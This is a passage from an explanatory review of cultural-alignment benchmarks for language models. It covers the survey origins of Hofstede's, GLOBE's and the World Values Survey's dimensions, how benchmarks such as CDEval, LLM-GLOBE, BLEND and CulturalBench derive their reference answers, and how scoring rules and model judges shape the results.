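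Five of the countries, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, were ethnically diverse. In these countries, the models' shared answer matched the people's on every question about religious values, but the models agreed with one another more than the people did. A benchmark that compared only the national answers would have given the models full marks on these questions. Models were more uniform than people on ten of the twelve topics in these countries, and on eight of the twelve in five less diverse countries, including Japan. Some of this uniformity comes from the study's design, because the 60 "respondents" for each country were ten models given six prompts each, and several of the models came from the same family.

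### Doing without the list of countries

Calculations like these take national borders as given and measure how well they match cultural differences. AlKhamissi and colleagues draw on an older objection from the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson, who argued in 1992 that nation states are products of politics, colonial history and movement across borders, so there is no reason to expect each one to contain a natural cultural unit. Finding a large share of variation between countries would not refute this argument, because that history could have produced the variation.

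Taras and colleagues recount that the British created Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. BLEND's unit "Northern Nigeria" shares its name with one of those colonies, so dividing a country into smaller units may still follow boundaries that colonial officials drew.

But borders also create common practices, as the Indian answers about traffic suggest. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation, which is useful where regulation matters, as one layer alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties. They propose testing how a concept such as freedom or kinship is used in legal, religious, activist and everyday speech, which would reveal differences within a country.

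Zhou and colleagues question the habit of sorting people into cultures before studying what they do. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which treats identity as something people build through interaction. One of their examples is an exchange between two Latina high-school students, recorded by the linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton. One girl asks in Spanish what the other is looking at. The other tells her, in English, not to speak Spanish to her because her Spanish isn't that good. The girls belonged to rival gangs and were disputing who counted as authentically Mexican. A nationality label would not show this dispute, even though both girls treated Spanish as a mark of being Mexican.

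This view also casts doubt on datasets that collect statements like "in group X, people believe Y" from the web. People in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", and other Americans know this about them. A system that gathers such remarks misses any custom that nobody mentions. It collects what people say about Midwesterners, which is how Zhou and colleagues define a stereotype.

Instead of using countries to stand for cultures, they suggest studying comment threads in which people enforce or contest a norm, though they admit that computational methods are a long way from modelling culture this way. The relevant boundary between groups may be easier to find for a particular product. They argue that for a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality.

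Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, argues that evaluators should start by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?", which means working out the relations and situations in which a cultural claim holds. Planning a meal after a funeral calls for cultural knowledge, while converting grams to ounces probably does not. The title refers to softmax, the function that turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities and favours the most likely options. Mwesigwa worries that the most frequent expression is treated as the appropriate one.

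Mwesigwa also follows the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who argued that some cultural universals must exist, since otherwise people from different cultures could not communicate. On this view, an evaluation should relate what people across cultures share to what is particular to each culture. The paper raises a good question for evaluation designers, but it is short and offers no test or procedure.

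Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) come closer to a procedure in *Meta-Cultural Competence*. They argue that any list of cultures will be incomplete because a culture can form at almost any intersection of traits. One of their examples is dog lovers from Albuquerque. They therefore focus on how a system handles unfamiliar groups.

They explain this with a thought experiment, adapted from one by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two pairs of friends are stranded on two islands, one member of each pair on either side, and they exchange messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of both friendships, then cuts the line and impersonates the friends on the far island. Now a third pair is shipwrecked, and a newcomer asks to talk to a friend whose style the octopus has never observed. The octopus has four options:

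- It can deny that the friend is there, which amounts to refusing service to an unfamiliar group.
- It can carry on with the patterns it knows and produce odd replies. Saha and colleagues compare this to models that make things up about under-represented cultures.
- It can stop at fixed intervals to learn new patterns, much as developers fine-tune models on new cultural datasets. Newcomers may not arrive on that schedule.
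- It can notice that the pattern is unfamiliar, keep the conversation going while it learns, and adapt quickly.

Saha and colleagues call the last ability meta-cultural competence. In people, it includes knowing that customs vary, explaining one's own assumptions and asking about the other person's. A model with this competence might ask which festival a user is celebrating before suggesting a dish. The competence is hard to measure. In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, they describe their own example of how to measure it as imperfect and say nobody knows whether existing cultural datasets are suitable for this.

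### The case for keeping countries

National averages can still be useful when the between-country share of variance is small. In the worked example, only 17% of the variance lies between A and B, yet one person in four in A rates obedience at 8 or higher, compared with two in four in B. Knowing this would help a developer who must choose one default for each country.

Even units coarser than countries can be informative. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied people's ratings of whether content was safe, using a well-known scheme that groups countries into a few cultural zones. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped to explain the ratings even after they accounted for standard demographics. The effect was statistically significant, though not necessarily large. They also estimate that about 10% of the items were culturally sensitive, meaning that raters would be likely to misclassify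 them as safe if some cultures were poorly represented. This partly answers Mwesigwa's question of "when".

Finer units also require more data. The Indian study used 25 people and 15,275 answers to cover five regions. Five respondents for each of India's 28 states and eight union territories would mean 180 people and about 110,000 answers. Five people is still a small sample. If four of them agree and one of the four changes her mind, the region no longer has an answer. East India had an answer to 53.6% of the questions, the lowest share of the five regions, and the researchers take this as a sign of greater diversity there. Another five respondents might have produced a different ranking.

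Splitting countries into smaller areas also solves only half of the problem. Taras and colleagues note that these areas are more uniform but harder to tell apart, so the second of their two conditions fails. They would prefer a small number of distinct groups, wherever the members live. But a benchmark builder would find it harder to recruit people by social class than by nationality, and few users tell a chatbot their class.

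A sensible compromise is to choose the unit of culture for each topic. Countries work for questions about traffic law or school exams, but questions about festivals should be grouped by region or religion. A benchmark that uses national averages can also report the spread around them with little extra work, if its builders kept the individual answers.

### What 170 countries can show

Comparing countries can also reveal things about models that no single country's score would. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether models capture how countries resemble one another. It covers nine topics, including food, religion, holidays and currency. For each topic, the researchers asked a model the same question about 170 countries, recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer, and calculated how similar the answers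 for different countries were.

The result is a map of which countries the model treats as alike, and two numbers summarise it. Effective rank estimates how many distinct patterns the map contains, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree. Currency has many patterns and little agreement, because most countries have their own. House numbers look much the same everywhere. Religion has a few patterns, with countries in separate blocs. Food should have many patterns but also a good deal of agreement, since countries share staples and ways of cooking.

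*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that all eight models treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine were unique to it. A comparison of countries revealed this assumption in the models, and critics object to the same assumption in country-based benchmarks.

The human data are less solid. Eighty people, five from each of 16 world regions, ranked the topics by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They too placed national dishes, along with currency, near the country-specific end, and convenience foods near the common end. The models therefore seem to err more by failing to capture what cuisines share than by treating them as different.

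The researchers also tested whether the measure predicts how well a model serves unfamiliar users. Six models recommended recipes to simulated users modeled on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. Across 1,200 conversations, the Llama models, which had done well on the map, asked better questions and suggested more fitting recipes. The Gemma models did worse, despite strong results on older tests of facts. The new measure predicted success better than existing ones did. Seven of the volunteers ranked a sample of the conversations much as the automated judge had, though they found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés.

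The study used only English and tested only openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters, so it does not show how the largest commercial models would do. It also represents each country as a single point on the map, so a model that captured none of the differences between Assam and Gujarat could score as well as one that captured them all.

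## Where do the cultural dimensions come from?

Benchmarks about values usually compare countries on cultural dimensions, such as individualism or power distance (how far people accept unequal power). Researchers derived most of these dimensions from surveys of people, decades before language models existed, and the questions in those surveys limited which dimensions they could find.

### From a questionnaire to a dimension

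Somebody first writes the questions. Researchers put them to a sample of people in each country, average the answers by country, and look for questions whose averages rise and fall together from one country to the next. Suppose four countries give these average answers on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children should obey their parents | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
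| Adults should live near their parents | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| People should save for the future | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| People should persevere with dull work | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no such link, and −1 means that one rises as the other falls. The two questions about parents correlate at 0.99, and the two about saving and work correlate at 1. The correlation between either question about parents and either question about saving and work is 0.

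Factor analysis is a family of methods for replacing many correlated questions with a few underlying scales, called factors. In a common version, principal components, a program finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variation between countries, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Two factors capture almost all of the variation in the table, about half each. A researcher, not the program, names each factor based on the questions that correlate most strongly with it, perhaps choosing "family closeness" for one and "thrift" for the other.

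Countries A and D are the furthest apart on family closeness and identical on thrift. If nobody had asked about saving or dull work, A and D would have looked like opposites, and neither more respondents nor better statistics could have revealed the thrift factor.

### What IBM didn't ask

Geert Hofstede built his first four dimensions from surveys that IBM carried out among employees of its subsidiaries in 72 countries between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede recounts in *What did GLOBE really measure?* (2006) that the company designed the questionnaires as a management tool. Its researchers interviewed staff in nine countries and wrote questions about issues that employees or managers considered relevant to their work.

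Two dimensions came from a factor analysis of how much employees valued 14 features of an ideal job. One factor contrasted personal time and freedom on the job with training, good physical conditions and the chance to use one's skills. Hofstede interpreted the last three as things a company does for its employees, and named the factor individualism versus collectivism. The other factor contrasted good relations with managers and colleagues with features such as high earnings and advancement. He first called it social versus ego orientation, and later masculinity versus femininity.

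For power distance and uncertainty avoidance, Hofstede searched the data for questions whose country averages correlated strongly, and used three for each index. Uncertainty avoidance is meant to capture how anxious a society is about the unknown. Its three questions ask whether employees should ever break company rules, whether they intend to stay more than five years, and how stressed they feel at work. Among individuals, more stressed employees tended to be less likely to plan to stay. The questions fit together as an index only when whole countries are compared.

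The Chinese Culture Connection, a team led by the psychologist Michael Harris Bond, started from a different list. It asked Chinese scholars which values were fundamental to Chinese people and turned their suggestions into a 40-item Chinese Value Survey. The team gave the survey to students in 22 countries and published the results in 1987. Factor analysis again produced four dimensions, three of which correlated highly with three of Hofstede's.

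The fourth dimension in the Chinese survey matched none of Hofstede's. It set perseverance and thrift against personal stability, respect for tradition and the return of favours, and it correlated at 0.70 with economic growth. Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance had no match in the Chinese survey. Some of the difference could come from who answered, since the Chinese survey went to students and Hofstede's to IBM employees. But Hofstede describes the fourth dimension as new because it came from "questions not asked before".

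The three matches support Hofstede's dimensions. A list of values from Chinese scholars and a set of personnel questions from an American company produced much the same contrasts between countries, so those contrasts don't depend heavily on who wrote the questions.

Bond's team had called its new factor Confucian work dynamism. Hofstede adopted it as his fifth dimension in 1991 and renamed it long-term orientation, reasoning that respondents in at most six of the countries had heard of Confucius. His sixth, indulgence versus restraint, came from Michael Minkov's analysis of another questionnaire, the World Values Survey. *Hofstede's fifth dimension* (2010) describes a factor analysis of ten questions from the same survey, chosen because they seemed related to long-term orientation. One of the two resulting factors correlated strongly with the original. This supports the dimension, although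 the researchers already knew what to look for.

### McSweeney's objections

In *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and their Consequences* (2002), the management scholar Brendan McSweeney challenged the assumptions behind Hofstede's model, including the idea that national cultures systematically cause what people do. A teaching page from Tallinn University lists two of his objections, that IBM is not typical of a nation and that its employees do not represent a country.

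Hofstede (2002) replied that McSweeney had dwelt on details of the IBM analysis without "a word" about its validation on other data. Uncertainty avoidance, for instance, correlates across countries with neuroticism and lower well-being. Hofstede also compared matched groups of employees in seven occupational categories, so a gap between two countries doesn't just reflect a comparison of engineers in one with clerks in the other. The differences between countries are therefore informative if IBM hired similar people everywhere, even if the averages are not representative.

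Later evidence is mixed. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites work that recovered some of the structure in new samples, and an analysis of 598 studies that found modest links between the four original dimensions and outcomes at work. But *Claiming too much, delivering too little* (McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou, 2016) tested one of Hofstede's favourite generalisations, about industrial conflict, and found that it had no predictive power. The dimensions seem better at describing differences between countries than at predicting what will happen in them. Validation of this kind can also support only dimensions that somebody has already proposed, so it would not have revealed that long-term orientation was missing.

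### Uncertainty avoidance, measured twice

For GLOBE, a study of leadership that Robert House conceived in 1991, House's team chose the dimensions first and then wrote questions for them, the reverse of Hofstede's order. The team took Hofstede's five dimensions, split collectivism and masculinity into two each, and added humane orientation and performance orientation, which made nine. About 17,000 managers in 62 societies rated both how things are ("practices") and how things should be ("values") on each dimension.

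GLOBE measures uncertainty avoidance partly by asking whether a society spells out its requirements in detail so that citizens know what to do, whereas Hofstede asked about stress and staying with the firm. GLOBE's practice scores correlate with Hofstede's index at −0.62, and its value scores at 0.35. Countries that rank high on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance therefore tend to rank low on GLOBE's measure of practices.

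Hofstede's explanation is that managers cannot easily compare their own society with others, so they describe it by its shortcomings, and those who want clear rules complain that there are none. Venaik and Brewer (2010), in *Avoiding uncertainty in Hofstede and GLOBE*, instead conclude that Hofstede's score measures stress, GLOBE's practices score measures how rule-bound a society is, and GLOBE's values score measures how rule-bound people would like it to be. Their account fits the wording of the questions well and doesn't assume that anyone misjudged their own country.

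The shared label has misled researchers. In an example from the University of Queensland, one project on corruption used Hofstede's scores and concluded that the most corrupt countries avoided uncertainty most, while another used GLOBE's and concluded the opposite. Alipour (2019), in *The conceptual difference really matters*, finds that researchers often substitute one measure for the other as if they were equivalent.

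Hofstede's reanalysis of GLOBE's data shows how much judgement factor analysis involves. He took the country averages for all 78 questions. A standard cut-off kept 18 factors, while a graph of how much variation each factor explained suggested keeping eight or five. He tried both and found the five-factor version clearer. It resembled his own five dimensions, though the match for masculinity was marginal. House's team had nine dimensions for the same answers. Hofstede argued that his version reflected how the respondents thought, while GLOBE's reflected how the researchers thought, but his version also depended on his own choice of how many factors to keep.

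Hofstede also objected that GLOBE's design reflected American dominance, since most of its 25 editors and authors had degrees from US universities. He acknowledged that his own analysis was the work of a single Dutch researcher.

### Ten questions and two axes

The World Values Survey samples the adult population, so it avoids the complaint about IBM employees. It grew out of a European survey in the 1980s, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart coordinated it for many years. He and Christian Welzel used it to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

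Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt this map for 88 countries from ten survey measures. These cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, plus two indices: one of personal autonomy, the other of post-materialism (roughly, giving freedom and participation priority over security). The calculation standardises each country's average answers, extracts the first two principal components and rescales them:

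- horizontal position = 1.81 × first component + 0.38
- vertical position = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

Researchers place a language model on the map by asking it the same questions and applying the same weights to its answers. Nguyen and Ahmad did this with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten landed in the self-expression half. The other two could not be placed because they refused to answer some of the questions, such as how justifiable abortion is.

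Better sampling does not add topics to the ten measures, none of which concerns saving, hospitality or care for ageing parents. Two societies that differ mainly on these topics could appear close together on the map. A model could also appear close to a country whose people would find the model's advice on family matters strange.

### What the AI benchmarks take over

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews fourteen instruments for measuring the values of language models. Five consist of new questions based on an existing theory, five give models questionnaires written for people, and four draw on established tests, surveys or collections of items. The paper's own benchmark, also called GYROval, uses new questions to score models on the two axes of the World Values Survey map.

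*CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a popular benchmark, combines Hofstede's six dimensions with seven areas of life, such as family, work and the arts. GPT-4 wrote the questions for each combination. Each question has two options, one for each end of a dimension, and neither is right or wrong. Research students from the team's own group checked that the options matched the dimension and that the situations were realistic. This left 2,953 questions. A model's score on a dimension is the share of its answers that fall at one end, so 0.5 means no leaning.

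Hofstede's first four dimensions came from questions about jobs at one company, and CDEval extends them to family life and art. A factor analysis of people's answers could test whether the dimensions are still coherent in those areas, but Wang and colleagues gave the questions only to models, including GPT-4, which had written them. GPT-4's score for uncertainty avoidance was 0.40 overall but ranged from 0.27 on family questions to 0.59 on wellness, so a different mix of topics would have produced a different leaning. The forced choice also matters. When GPT-4 was given 60 of the questions without the options, five sixths of its answers were balanced between the two sides.

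The comparison with countries is shakier. Wang and colleagues divide Hofstede's national scores, which run from roughly 0 to 100, by 100 and calculate

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + distance),

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared gaps on the six dimensions. GPT-3.5, asked in English, had a similarity of 0.78 to the United States, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.28. But Hofstede's scores are not percentages. An uncertainty avoidance score of 46 does not mean that 46% of a country's people would pick the cautious option.

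The zero point of Hofstede's scale is partly a matter of convention. *CulturePark* (2024) trains models on simulated cross-cultural conversations and scores them with Hofstede's later 24-question survey. The scoring formulas include constants that researchers can set to keep the results between 0 and 100, or to line up new data with his old data. The CulturePark team chose these constants before measuring how far each model was from Hofstede's figures, so different constants would have given different distances.

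*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) takes its nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE and compares four American and four Chinese models in two formats. In the closed format, a model plays an employee or manager in a particular industry and rates 75 survey statements from 1 to 7. In the open format, it writes its own answers to 900 practical questions, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit, and a jury of four models scores the answers.

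The jury consisted of two American and two Chinese models. Karinshak and colleagues had people rate a sample of answers, then calculated the weights for the models' scores that best reproduced those ratings. GPT-4 got a weight of 0.62 and Claude 0.43, while the two Chinese models got −0.02 and 0.01. Despite the even split by nationality, the combined score therefore depended almost entirely on the American models. It matched human ratings well on answers held back for testing, and the Chinese models may have added little that the American ones had not already supplied.

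Some AI researchers define cultural dimensions without surveys. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, built a system for culturally aware language models around three dimensions of their own: contextuality, interpersonality and normativity. They justify these with theories of communication, not factor analysis. This avoids relying on Hofstede's questionnaire, but it leaves the choice of dimensions entirely to the designers.

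### One model, several cultures

CDEval and LLM-GLOBE both measured uncertainty avoidance in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models are long out of date, and the two teams may have used different versions, but the comparison shows how the inherited scales affect the results. In the table, the human scores for CDEval are Hofstede's published figures divided by 100, and those for LLM-GLOBE are the GLOBE figures that Karinshak and colleagues used.

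| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Midpoint | People in the US | People in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDEval (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| LLM-GLOBE, ratings (1 to 7) | 2.77 | 3.26 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.28 |
| LLM-GLOBE, written answers (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 4.48 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.28 |

In all three rows, GPT-4 scores slightly above GPT-3.5 and closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Its score is below the midpoint in the first two rows and above it in the third, so whether GPT-4 counts as avoiding uncertainty depends on the row.

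Americans avoid uncertainty more than Chinese people do on Hofstede's scale, but less on GLOBE's. A developer who wanted GPT-4 to suit Chinese users better would therefore have to make it less cautious according to CDEval, which uses Hofstede's scale, and more cautious according to LLM-GLOBE, which uses GLOBE's.

Part of the gap between LLM-GLOBE's two formats may come from the scoring. In the paper's sample statement, a company stresses orderliness even at the expense of innovation, and 1 means "strongly agree". Agreement signals high uncertainty avoidance, but a model that fully agrees gets the lowest number, so scorers have to reverse the scale. Karinshak and colleagues, however, write that numerical answers need no further steps before scoring. Reversing GPT-4's numerical average would give 8 − 3.26 = 4.74, close to its 4.48 for written answers. This is only a suspicion, because other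 statements may run the other way.

Even questionnaires that use Hofstede's dimensions can produce different results. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study by Masoud and colleagues in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's later survey matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. On CDEval, which uses the same six dimensions, every model Wang and colleagues compared was closer to rich Western countries than to the rest. On the World Values Survey map, earlier GPT models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A report that a model "has Western values" or "has Chinese values" is hard to interpret unless it names the questionnaire.

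Converting everything to one scale would not settle the matter because, as Didenko and colleagues point out, the main theories do not translate into one another. For example, a score for self-direction in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory has no corresponding point on the scale from traditional to secular values.

### Does an answer mean the same thing from a model?

Even a well-made scale can mislead if two groups use it differently. Measurement invariance is the property of measuring the same thing in the same way across groups. Researchers test for it with a simple model of how a person answers a question:

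answer = baseline + loading × trait + error.

The trait is what the scale is supposed to measure, the loading is how strongly the question reflects it, and the baseline is the expected answer from someone whose trait score is zero. The tests first require that the same questions belong to the same factors in both groups, then also that the loadings are equal, and finally that the baselines are equal too. Researchers need equal baselines before they can compare group averages.

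Signing a petition is one of the ten measures behind the World Values Survey map. In a country where petitioners risk arrest, people will sign less often than equally self-expressive people elsewhere, so comparing averages would make fear look like a difference in values.

Language models fail such tests in more basic ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers did not group into the five factors found in people. Some scales still looked reliable on the usual check, which measures whether answers to related questions correlate, so that check alone would have missed the problem.

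LLM-GLOBE seems to contain a similar case. The Chinese model GLM-4 averaged above 5 out of 7 on all nine dimensions when it rated statements. It scored 6.44 for power distance, which would make it extremely hierarchical, but only 2.19 in its written answers. Karinshak and colleagues attribute such patterns to how each model uses the rating scale, and they trust the written format more.

Some evidence supports that preference. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models' answers to value questionnaires also fit the factors found in human data poorly. But when researchers inferred values from text that models wrote freely, the results largely reproduced the structure of Schwartz's theory. The poor fit may therefore be due more to the questionnaire format than to a flaw in the idea that a model's output expresses values.

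Models may also differ in ways that no human questionnaire was designed to detect. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), researchers gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, and a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models. Anyone using such questionnaires to give models several scores should check how independently those scores vary.

Another difficulty with Hofstede's dimensions is that they come from country averages. Venaik and Brewer (2013), in *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models*, warn against using Hofstede or GLOBE scores to infer how individuals or organisations behave. McSweeney calls such inferences the ecological fallacy in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013). A language model is neither a country nor a person, so it's unclear which level of analysis applies to it.

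CDEval can still be useful if researchers claim less for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* treats CDEval's six dimensions as fixed families of contrasting choices, useful for studying whether a model can change its behaviour on request, and limits its claims to the benchmark. This use doesn't require uncertainty avoidance to mean the same thing in GPT-4 as in Japan. But it doesn't support the claim people most often want from a cultural benchmark, that a model resembles some population.

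### Whose minds set the standard?

*Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs* (2026), a position paper at ICML, extends the objection about values to tests of whether models represent concepts as people do. These tests typically come from narrow Western populations, yet researchers treat them as universal standards, even though culture affects how people think as well as what they think about. The paper also argues that we shouldn't expect models trained on text from around the world to match one population, and that human tests assume stable mental structures, whereas small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers. It calls for evaluations designed for these models.

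The objection to a universal standard is sound, but it applies less directly to the cultural dimensions, because Hofstede, GLOBE and the World Values Survey all questioned people in dozens of countries. Their imbalance comes more from who wrote the questions and chose the factors than from who answered. The argument from global training data is weaker, because the text is mostly English, and comparing a model with English-speaking populations is one way to find out whether it leans towards them.

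Tests designed around language models might produce cleaner factors, but without evidence from people they still couldn't show whether a model's advice about saving money or caring for ageing parents suits the family that asked for it.

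## Who chooses the questions and the right answers?

Hofstede could find only the dimensions that IBM's questions allowed. A benchmark of everyday knowledge likewise depends on who writes its questions and who supplies the correct answers. Researchers still build on two benchmarks from 2024, BLEND and *CulturalBench*. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 English questions about 45 countries and regions.

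### How BLEND and CulturalBench got their answers

BLEND's question writers had six set topics, while CulturalBench's writers could use anything they had noticed in their own lives, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. A language model turned each idea into a question with four options, which the writer could edit. The writer then tried to make the question hard enough that an AI model would get it wrong, helped by suggestions such as negating the question. The researchers collected over 3,600 questions and removed those that weren't about a particular place, which left over 3,000.

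| | BLEND | CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Question writers | At least two native annotators per place | Annotators from each place, with a model's help |
| Source of the answers | Usually five people per place, in their own words | Five people per place, who could tick several of the four options |
| Treatment of similar answers | One or two annotators per place removed answers they thought invalid and merged variants such as "sleep" and "go to bed" | None needed, because the options were fixed |
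| Agreement required | None for short answers; the most votes for multiple choice | At least four people out of five for each correct option |
| Questions the researchers dropped | From multiple choice, those on which no answer got a second vote, among others | Those on which no option got four votes |

Letting people choose their own topics affected what CulturalBench covers. Food accounts for 38.9% of its Italian questions, and religion for 23.8% of its Israeli ones. These percentages come from small counts, though. The Italian share is 14 questions, and since some people wrote up to seven each, two people could have written them all.

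The four-out-of-five rule removed at least 43% of the questions that had passed the first check. Some were surely bad, but others probably concerned customs on which people in the same country differ. Chiu and colleagues noticed this problem with Welsh customs, which people in England often didn't know. They sent such questions to a second panel of people living in Wales, and did something similar for groups in the United States, such as African Americans. They couldn't do this for most other countries, because the recruitment site Prolific had no finer categories there. A regional custom in Peru therefore generally had to be familiar to four out of five Peruvians. The team also left out places with fewer than ten active annotators on Prolific.

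BLEND's team recruited annotators through Prolific for eight of its places, where between 40 and 119 people split the questions. In each of the other eight, the same five people answered every question. All five Ethiopians were men, and four had master's degrees. All five people from Assam were women, and everyone from Azerbaijan and West Java was under 30. When an annotator didn't know an answer, Myung and colleagues discarded the response and collected another. This happened 1.9 times per question in Northern Nigeria and 0.4 times in South Korea, which suggests the shared list of questions suited some places better than others.

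Translation can change the reference answer too. One English template asks for a popular weekend activity for a family with a child. Americans mentioned going to a park, bowling and swimming. In Northern Nigeria, three people wrote "sweeping" and one wrote "washing". The Hausa version appears to ask which housework children like best, so these answers were probably sensible. But a model that gets the question in English and suggests visiting relatives would be marked wrong under the stored answers.

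### When three people disagree with two

Suppose that 60% of a country's people say families eat rice at the main festival, and 40% say bread. Five annotators split three to two. One model always answers rice, another always answers bread, and a third answers rice 60% of the time and bread 40% of the time. Their average scores depend on the rule:

| Scoring rule | Always rice | Always bread | 60% rice, 40% bread |
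|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Any answer an annotator gave | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matching the distribution | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| At least four out of five | No score | No score | No score |

For the third rule, the score is

1 − ½ × (gap between the model's and the people's share for rice + the same gap for bread).

The model that always answers rice is 0.4 too high on rice and 0.4 too low on bread, so it scores 1 − ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6.

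Majority voting penalises the third model for resembling the population. Giving partial credit for minority answers doesn't fix this. If rice earns 0.6 points and bread 0.4, a model that answers rice with probability *p* earns 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p* on average, which is highest when it always answers rice. Accepting any annotator's answer gives minority answers full credit, but it can't distinguish between the three models and also accepts answers based on misunderstandings that nobody caught.

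Five people are also too few to reliably identify the majority answer. If each person gives one answer, a random panel of five from this country has a majority for bread about 32% of the time. Under the four-out-of-five rule, the designers would drop the question about 58% of the time. They would keep it with rice as the only correct answer about 34% of the time, and with bread about 9%. So a question can pass the test even when the country is divided on it.

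Letting each person give several answers helps only partly. Of the five Northern Nigerian annotators who answered BLEND's question about which holiday brings the whole family together, four named Eid and three named Christmas. Both answers count as correct in BLEND's short-answer version, but only Eid could be the correct option in the multiple-choice version. Under CulturalBench's rule, the same votes would make Christmas a wrong answer.

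In CulturalBench, 142 questions have more than one correct option. In the benchmark's harder format, where a model must judge all four options correctly, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on those with more than one. For people, the difference was only 6.1 percentage points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on a single answer, for instance that Chinese people use chopsticks but not spoons.

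They also considered scoring probabilities, but decided it probably wouldn't change their conclusions because GPT-4o was more than 90% confident in about 92% of its true-or-false judgements. This is a weak reason, since a score based on the distribution would penalise that overconfidence. A better objection is the cost of recruiting enough respondents. With five, the standard error of a 60% share is 22 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about a hundred.

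Large surveys such as the World Values Survey do have enough respondents, but the models' answers are a problem. Oh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues in which irrelevant changes to the style of a prompt shifted the opinions models expressed as much as cultural instructions did. Matching a population also does not always meet a user's needs. The third model would give someone from a bread-eating family the wrong menu six times out of ten. An answer that mentions both foods, or a question about the family's customs, would serve that person better.

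### The norms in an email

Oh and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral tasks involve the same choices. In Korea, a professional email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather. Someone judging it by English business standards might well call this padding. A chatbot's Korean reply that opens with a casual "Good question!" may be grammatically correct but still sound awkward, because Korean speakers adjust their wording to social rank. The Global MMLU project found that even exam questions can depend on cultural knowledge.

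The choice of tasks also matters. Classifying beer reviews is of little use where alcohol is illegal. Polishing the English of non-native speakers would help millions of people, but Oh and colleagues say mainstream evaluations often overlook it.

Recruiting raters from many countries solves only part of the problem, because people use rating scales differently. Oh and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of the scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, an American might give model X a 6 and model Y a 4. A Japanese rater who prefers Y just as strongly might stay closer to the middle and give X a 4 and Y a 5. X would then win by an average of 5 to 4.5, although the two opinions should cancel out.

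Researchers can adjust for this by rescaling each rater's scores to have the same average and spread. But if Japanese users really are less satisfied with both models, rescaling hides that too. Asking raters which answer they prefer removes the need for a rating scale, but it doesn't show whether either answer was good enough.

Oh et al. rely on examples and earlier studies, and don't estimate how often such norms change a model's ranking. The email example is still convincing, because whoever writes a scoring guide has to count the remark about the weather as good, bad or irrelevant, and none of these choices is neutral.

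### Can a model judge know better than the model it judges?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many benchmark designers use models as judges. But to check whether a judge can mark answers about Egyptian manners, researchers need marks from Egyptians, which is the expense they were trying to avoid. Without those marks, a judge that learned from much the same text as the tested model may share its gaps and accept its mistakes unnoticed.

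Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, compared the marks given by five AI judges with those given by native speakers. The speakers wrote 70 prompts in Egyptian Arabic and 33 in Iraqi Arabic, set marking criteria for each, and graded three models' answers. No judge marked a model from its own developer. The best judge, GPT-5.4, differed from the human marks by an average of 10.2 percentage points. The other four gave marks that were 2.0 to 6.6 points too high overall, and all five judges were less accurate on cultural prompts than on linguistic ones.

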